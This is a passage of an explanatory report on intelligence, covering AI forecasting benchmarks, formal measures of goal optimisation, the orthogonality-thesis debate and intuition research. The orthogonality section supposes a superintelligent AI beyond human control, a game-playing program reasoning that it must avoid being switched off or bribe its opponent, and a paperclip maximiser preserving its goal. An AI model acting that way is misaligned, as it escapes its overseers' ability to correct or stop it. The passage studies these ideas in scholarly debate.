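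The comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given each planet's mass and the network was not. The network could hardly have worked out the mass from positions, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But this can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, which noticeably affect each other's motion, and again got a nonsensical law.

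Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network used rules of thumb that suited its original task. They found something similar in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When one of these networks had to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces. But the legal next moves on its incorrect board were often the same as on the real one, so it had kept enough information to predict a legal move.

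*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned which were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it would have needed to calculate gravity.

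Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding random noise during training to make the network more robust. When the network received the last hundred positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less well. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true. So the same kind of network can develop an internal model resembling either Kepler's or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it receives.

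The Kepler-like network made the better predictions, because fitting a curve to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the network that represented the force less well. Liu's team argue that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding the mechanism. They suspect that only the Newton-like network would work in radically new situations, but they did not test this. A rocket that pushed a planet off course would be a good test, since most of the hundred earlier positions would then lie on the planet's old ellipse.

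The two teams also measured different things. Vafa's team tested whether a network would use the force for a new task, and finding the force inside a network does not show that it would. Both teams had to decide in advance which laws to look for, so either could have missed an unfamiliar but coherent one. Their experiments show that a network can predict very accurately without grasping the underlying law, but not that training on prediction can never produce that grasp.

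### AI and the best human forecasters

A fair test of AI forecasting has to use events that have not happened yet, because a model may have been trained on reports of past ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run such tests since 2024. AI programs compete with one another, and ten experienced human forecasters answer some of the same questions. One question in the spring 2026 tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

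Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* explains the score, which is a version of the logarithmic score. For an event that happens, it is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A negative score means the Pros did better.

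| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave a 50% probability to what happened, the bots typically gave about 41%. At −0.26, the bots would have given 49.9%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equally good. In spring, when the gap was also small, the results were still compatible with the Pros leading by almost five points.

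The best individual people still outperform the best individual bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in spring. Adding more bots to a team does not help indefinitely. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions" from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. For these questions, the crowd's price or average forecast serves as a probability.

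The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected from past progress that AI would reach parity with superforecasters in November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

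Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

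The Metaculus results are the best reply so far, because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human forecasts up to date and noted that the Pros had led by a large margin. The Pros no longer had that lead in the two tournaments of 2026.

Another objection is that the questions favour whoever can process the most data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that AI has a built-in advantage on data series, which have long histories and clear base rates. Even some market questions involve such series, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients more often ask about new situations with little data. The spring results from Metaculus weakly support this objection, since the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no questions,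 but only 21 of the questions were numerical.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. This advantage is legitimate if success in prediction means accuracy, but because of it, equal scores are not evidence that people and AI systems would judge equally well from the same information.

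The most serious doubt is that models may copy the market's forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability with each market question, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that figure on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the effect of copying on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the market's figure and 68.1 with it. Submitting the figure unchanged would have scored 70.9.

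By this measure, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard added nothing to the market figure they saw. But copying can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, because even the market's latest figure on the day would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen the market's figure, and at least one wrote that it looked about right.

It is less certain that Cassi or the superforecasters are better than the market. Dominus tested 527 entries, and none was convincingly more accurate than the market after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters each pass the usual statistical threshold when tested alone, and Dominus defends singling them out because others had already named them. That defence is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had named it for scoring well on many of the same questions. The superforecasters' lead over the market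 was measured on only 57 questions.

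## Goal optimisation

To decide whether to evacuate the valley, the officer at the dam needs both a forecast and a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. Suppose she rates the outcomes more carefully than before. She puts the harm of an evacuation at 10 and the harm of a flood in a valley full of people at 50, while a flood in an empty valley adds nothing. With a 0.3 chance of a flood, the expected harm of not evacuating is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so she should evacuate. Evacuating has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a flood is above 10/50, or 0.2.

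Four officers face the same night, when the true chance of a flood is 0.3. All of them count an unprotected flood as 50.

| Officer | Her forecast | Cost she puts on evacuating | Evacuates if the chance is above | Decision | Average loss from her decision, by her own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | Evacuate | 0 |
| Mara | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | Stay | 5 |
| Olga | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | Stay | 5 |
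| Ines | 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 | Stay | 0 |

Mara forecasts as well as Ruth, but her goal optimisation is poor. She waits until a flood is more likely than not, and so loses 5 on average each such night. Olga loses the same amount because she acts correctly on a wrong forecast. Ines also stays, and she is right to. She is as skilled as Ruth but has a slightly different goal, perhaps because she is thinking of hospital patients who would suffer on the road.

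Economists call a number for how much someone values an outcome its *utility*, so the costs above are negative utilities. To find the *expected utility* of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Goal optimisation under uncertainty needs such numbers because a ranking of outcomes is not enough. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best, and must choose between two gambles. The first gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. If E is worth 10 instead, the second gamble is far better, and if A is a catastrophe, it is far worse, though the ranking is the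 same each time.

### Universal intelligence

Ruth has one problem and knows the costs. A general measure of goal optimisation has to combine results from many problems, including ones where the agent must first find out what works. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to write such a measure as a single formula in *Universal Intelligence*.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, so one environment can reward winning at chess and another can reward guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The formula is

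Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after any given history |
| *μ* | One environment |
| *E* | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
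| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in a ten-bit environment adds 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008, to its score. Even a perfect result in a twenty-bit environment adds only about 0.000001.

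Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because they think intelligent agents should expect the world to be simple, other things being equal. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth.

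Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher, and higher still if it looks one step further ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for none. Sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times the reward for resting, but a program that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom.

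The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a version of the score that researchers could use as a test.

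The main objection, which came partly from Hutter himself, is that scores depend on the choice of reference computer. The formula needs one because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Switching computers changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of twenty bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a program can produce, including doing nothing, some reference computer gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

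One of their constructions shows how badly the choice of reference computer can distort the scores. In one environment, a particular first action brings full reward for ever and any other brings none. A suitably strange reference computer gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Agents that happen to take the rewarded action first then score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001, however clever they are.

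The choice of computer does much less damage to prediction than to goal optimisation, because what an agent can learn depends on what it does. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions still sees what happens next, whatever it predicted, so it makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent might start by assuming that any departure from its routine will bring permanent disaster. Unless the routine is already going very badly, the agent will never depart from it and so will never discover its mistake.

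Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the few that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The formula makes the idea of general goal-reaching precise, but it leaves a large choice to whoever picks the computer.

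### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a measure that starts from a single result. In *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its *optimisation power* is

log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

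Suppose the dam has ten gates, each open or shut. There are 1,024 possible settings, and the officer finds one of the best four. Since 1,024/4 = 256, or 2⁸, she has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Twenty bits would mean hitting a target of about one in a million.

The main objection is that the measure doesn't account for how the agent reached the outcome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that trying every possibility would then usually count as the best method, since it always finds the top outcome. Yudkowsky's answer was to divide by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. In *How to measure optimisation power*, another LessWrong discussion, a defender argues that the measure already accounts for these resources. This is right if delay or waste makes the outcome itself worse, as when an officer finds the perfect gate setting the day after the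 flood. But if the ranking covers only the positions of the gates, the time and resources spent finding them don't affect the result.

Even dividing by resources doesn't fully separate intelligence from luck or privilege. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, observed that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he does not equate intelligence with raw bits in any one domain, and his full definition requires efficiency across many domains.

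The result also depends on which outcomes someone counts as possible. If they exclude 960 of the gate settings as too absurd to try, only 64 remain, and the officer's choice falls from 8 bits to 4. The choice of reference computer causes a similar problem. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so the second-best of eight outcomes always scores 2 bits, whether it is nearly perfect or nearly as bad as the rest. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes fixing this by measuring each outcome's utility from the worst one. But then anyone could push a score towards zero by adding a disaster that was never going to happen.

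### What "explicit" adds

Both measures judge an agent by its results alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could have a very high universal intelligence, since they care only about what an agent can achieve. In this report, *explicit* goal optimisation also requires the agent to have some representation of its goal, consider more than one action, and compare their expected results.

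This matters most when the goal changes. If the hospital is already empty, evacuating costs only 5, and Ruth can immediately work out that she should evacuate above 0.1. A clerk following a card that reads "evacuate above 0.2" makes the same decisions as Ruth on ordinary nights, but he will keep using 0.2 until someone gives him a new card.

A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. This keeps the room comfortable, although the thermostat doesn't compare actions or forecast anything. If someone leaves a window open in January, it keeps the heating on while the heat escapes. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to call something an optimiser only when knowing its goal makes its behaviour easier to predict than knowing its mechanism does. We can already predict what a thermostat will do from its two switching rules, so saying that its goal is a room at about 20 degrees adds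 nothing useful.

Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, so Yudkowsky counts it as a powerful optimisation process, though a very inefficient one. It is not explicit, because it has no representation of a goal and doesn't compare the expected results of different designs. Instead, organisms with different genes live and die, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes. Sometimes selection doesn't even follow a consistent ranking, because one gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

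A chess program that searches is the clearest case of explicit optimisation. Its programmers give it the goal of winning, and it compares moves by the positions they could lead to. Yudkowsky notes that someone playing against Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. Deep Blue's optimisation was explicit but narrow, because it could only evaluate chess moves.

People can fall somewhere in between. In 1984 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published experiments in which volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory. On each turn a volunteer chose the number of workers, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring output to a target of 9,000 tons and keep it there. The rule, which the volunteers didn't know, was

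new output (in thousands of tons) = 2 × workers (in hundreds) − last output, plus −1, 0 or 1 at random.

This is hard to control. Without the random part, someone who starts at 6,000 tons and keeps hiring 900 workers gets 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again. With practice, the volunteers became much better at hitting the target, but no better at answering questions about how output would respond to a change in the workforce. Telling people how to reach the target improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when the volunteers also had to think aloud as they worked.

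The volunteers had an explicit goal, but their way of reaching it was largely not explicit. In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found evidence that people in this task mostly remember which workforce size worked in which situation, somewhat like Block's table, so the volunteers may not have been calculating unconsciously either. Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry argued the same year that people who control the factory well spend most of their time near the target, so they see fewer situations and have less chance to learn how the factory behaves in general. Psychologists have since turned similar simulations into tests of individual ability.

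### Prediction and steering

*If Anyone Builds It* divides the work of intelligence into prediction and *steering*, which means bringing about some outcomes rather than others. Steering is broader than explicit goal optimisation because it can use any method. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares emphasise that good predictors converge on the same predictions, whereas good steerers may aim for any outcome. As Olga improves, her forecast should move towards Ruth's, but Ines could become the best decision-maker on the river and still stay on nights when Ruth evacuates.

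Yudkowsky and Soares think wrong predictions and wrong goals pose importantly different problems for people who build AI. Suppose engineers train a system to predict the next picture from a camera pointed at the sky. Any method that works will expect blue, grey or black, and not plaid. If the system still makes mistakes, more data and computing power may correct them without anyone having to understand what went wrong. Extra power will not correct a wrong goal in the same way, because the system can become better at pursuing that goal. Capable systems can differ much more in their goals than in their means of reaching them. A driving instructor, for example, can teach people well without knowing where they will later want to go.

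For a formal basis they turn to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns someone who chooses between gambles, and assumes four things about her preferences:

1. She can compare any two gambles.
2. Her preferences don't go in circles.
3. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.
4. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when someone mixes the same third gamble into both in equal measure.

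Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had given each outcome a utility and were maximising expected utility. The theorem fixes the utilities except for their zero point and unit. For example, if Ruth doubles both her figures, to 20 and 100, she still evacuates when the probability is above 0.2.

People who violate the conditions can make themselves worse off. An officer who prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the plan she started with. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour anyway. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them, he has either wasted his energy on jumping or passed up a good deal. He let his failure to reach the grapes affect his prediction of how they would taste.

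The theorem supports the idea that a mind can have any goal, because its conditions rule out inconsistent preferences but not strange ones, such as preferring more floods to fewer. It gives less support to the idea that minds contain beliefs as well as goals, since von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices.

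Both theorems are about patterns of choice, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so neither theorem shows that a mind has separate parts for prediction and steering. The clerk with the card makes the same choices as someone who considers a flood five times worse than an evacuation, though he has never thought about how bad either would be. An observer who sees an officer evacuate can't tell whether she gave the flood a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 50 or a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 200, since evacuating at a loss of 10 makes sense either way.

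Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real AI systems may not have separate parts for prediction and steering. They add that good prediction requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan.

### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout the argument for AI risk?

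If an AI system's capability doesn't determine its goal, a very capable system could have a terrible goal. Many people who think that AI poses an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction, rely on this possibility. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) sets out the argument as follows.

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
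2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means *general* intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper on the thesis equates intelligence roughly with "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". An argument that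 uses one word in two senses is invalid, so they ask whether either sense could work in both premises.

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. Ethics is a domain of interest, so a superintelligence should be better than people at thinking about it. People who grow up with a bizarre goal can reflect on it and give it up, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon conclude that the orthogonality thesis is hard to believe on this reading.

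Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs that play chess and Go already have superhuman skill of this kind, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. A dangerous program would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason that far beyond the game wouldn't also question whether winning at Go is worth pursuing.

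They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison doesn't help them much, because the general changes her immediate goals for the sake of victory, a final goal she never questions. She is still reasoning instrumentally, though with a wider view than the soldier.

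In its discussion of the thesis, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also describes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This combines this report's categories of prediction and goal optimisation, and is broad enough to include foreseeing that someone might switch the machine off. Intelligence could plausibly have this meaning in both premises.

Häggström (2021) defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is usually to keep its current goal. It might switch if a more powerful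 AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised a huge number of them in return, because giving up its old goal would then be the best way to serve it.

Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that the argument seems to prevent a Go-playing superintelligence from having, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that the machine could consider this thought, but whether it should believe it depends on what "utility" means. If it means winning games of Go, the thought is false, and intelligence helps avoid false beliefs. If it means human suffering, the machine could agree that the thought is true and still not care.

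Häggström admits one serious gap in his reply. Intelligence would tend to lead to good goals, and most of his reply would fail, if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without removing it.

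The wording is ambiguous, as Müller and Cannon found, but the disagreement is mainly about how reflection would affect a system's goals. Häggström has the stronger argument for a system with a single settled goal, because goal optimisation gives it no reason to abandon that goal. He concedes, however, that his reply assumes such goals are possible, and he doubts that people have them. The orthogonality thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it can't show how likely a dangerous goal is. A system with goals as unsettled as a person's might well change them on reflection. Häggström considers the possibility that such changes would stop at only a limited number of goals, in which case the one a system reached could depend on the goals its designers first gave it.

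## Intuition

An intuition comes from learned recognition, as when the colleague at the dam feels that something is wrong but can't say why. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), endorse Herbert Simon's explanation that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. For Simon, intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If he is right, the colleague's hunch is no more mysterious than a small child's ability to tell a dog from a cat, which the child can't explain either.

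Other people can sometimes find the cues that an expert can't report. In the early 1990s, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who cared for seriously ill newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. New nurses could then learn to look for these cues deliberately, though this would become intuition only once practice had made it quick.

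Intuition, unlike instinct, is learned. A newborn turns towards a touch on its cheek without practice, but nobody is born able to hear that a gate's motor is failing. Even intuitions about logic seem to take time to develop. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which young people relied heavily on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles before their correct intuitions had matured.

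A guess uses no relevant cue, so over many attempts it does no better than chance. People can't always tell whether they are guessing, because intuition can draw on information that is active in memory but not consciously retrieved, as *Semantic versus perceptual priming* explains. Psychologists study this with sets of three words. In some sets, the words have a hidden link. "Dive", "light" and "rocket", for example, can all follow "sky". In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues found that people could pick out the linked sets at a rate better than chance, even when they couldn't find the linking word.

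Intuition also differs from emotion, although a hunch often comes with unease. The colleague may feel uneasy because the water sounds different tonight or because he slept badly, but he has recognised something about the dam only in the first case. People can also recognise things without emotion, as when a chess player glances at a stranger's game and sees a checkmate.

### Recognition in chess

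Simon's account grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but better ones. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) studied what chess players take in at a glance. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with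 real positions, and the master had no advantage.

The master therefore didn't just have a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces such as a king behind three pawns. If short-term memory holds only about five items, someone who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The master wasn't relying on memories of whole games either. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions but recalled those four hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces compared with 79%). Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

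The result for random boards, now a textbook classic, was slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one player at each level.

Stronger players have only a small advantage on random boards. On the *Elo* scale used to rate chess players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much against them. Gobet and Simon found that players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions, but only one more from random positions. This fits the theory of chunks well, because someone who knows thousands of patterns will sometimes find one on a random board by chance. A computer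 simulation that had learned chunks from real games also recalled more from random boards as it learned more chunks.

These experiments support Simon's account only indirectly, because they tested how well players remembered positions rather than how well they chose moves. Fast games are a closer test, because players have little time to calculate. In 2004 Bruce Burns found that results in such games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall skill. Quick calculation may still explain some of this relationship.

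### Fast and slow thinking

*Dual-process theory* divides thinking into two types. *System 1*, which includes intuition, is fast, automatic and almost effortless. An educated adult uses it to see that half of 100 is 50. *System 2* is slow and effortful, and most people need it to multiply 17 by 24.

A well-known puzzle shows how System 1 and System 2 are supposed to interact. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at top American universities get this wrong, and about 90% at some less selective ones. In the standard version of dual-process theory, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents, and people get the right answer only if System 2 corrects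 it.

If so, most people who end up with the right answer should start with the wrong one. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested this by asking people to answer each problem twice. In one type of problem, an event has 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and a person picked at random is described as "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make a technician more likely. In the other type, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements when logic and common knowledge gave opposite answers.

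People first gave the answer that came to mind, and then took as long as they liked over a second answer. To prevent slow thinking at the first stage, some experiments set a three-second limit, barely longer than people needed to read the question. Some also made people remember a pattern of dots while they answered. The table gives the average results of four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Boxer problems | Logic problems |
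|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

Most people still gave wrong answers, as the standard theory predicts. But when the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right in 75% of cases for the boxer problems and 88% for the logic problems. Neither the time limit nor the dots made this less common.

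With only two possible answers, some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Control problems, where the quick association led to the right answer, help to estimate how many. At most 10% of first answers to the boxer controls were wrong, and at most 27% for the logic controls. Blind guesses are right as often as they are wrong, so if people guessed equally often on both versions, lucky guesses could explain at most 10 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers to the boxer problems, and 27 of the 46 points for the logic problems. The evidence for correct intuitions is therefore much stronger for the boxer problems.

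In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues from many experimental results that no type of answer belongs exclusively to slow thinking. One large study of reasoning errors found that restricting people's ability to deliberate reduced their accuracy only from 62% to 52%. But no experiment can rule out all deliberation, because the theory of fast and slow thinking doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as slow.

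De Neys also finds a logical problem in the standard theory. The theory holds that System 2 is activated when its answer would differ from System 1's, but the two answers can't be compared until System 2 has already produced its own. He avoids this circularity by proposing that System 1 produces several intuitions at once. If one is much stronger than the others, the person gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, the person notices the conflict and starts to deliberate.

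These correct intuitions may not involve any sense of logic. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, discuss two arguments about cancer:

- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured.
- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared.

Only the first argument is valid, since a cure might leave a harmless lump. But in both, the conclusion repeats words from the premises without negating any of them. In an earlier experiment by Ghasemi's team, this kind of matching affected people's quick judgements even when the argument was invalid. People may therefore be using a shortcut that usually agrees with logic.

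In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) point out that this could undermine other evidence for logical intuitions. Researchers often treat "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" as a case where logic conflicts with belief, because the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. If people intuitively think it does follow, they will feel no conflict.

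This objection weakens the claim that people have an intuitive grasp of logic, but not the claim that they can quickly recognise right answers. It also applies less directly to the boxer problems, where people have to use numbers. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports more evidence of correct intuitions in problems of that type, although people might be using a shortcut there too, by choosing the bigger group.

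The division into two systems is also not clear-cut. Speed, automaticity and lack of awareness don't always occur together, and some researchers think the two systems differ only in degree, as *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* notes. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a reply to De Neys, agrees that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several don't set a fast process against a slow one. But it argues that studies of people with brain damage still show two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational. So there may well be different processes, but speed is a poor way to tell them apart.

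### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because a baseless intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do, even though the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

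Fire crew commanders generally meet both conditions. Buildings give signs before they collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Klein found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it only if they foresaw a problem. Their intuition is much less trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, such as a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the structural supports is already damaged.

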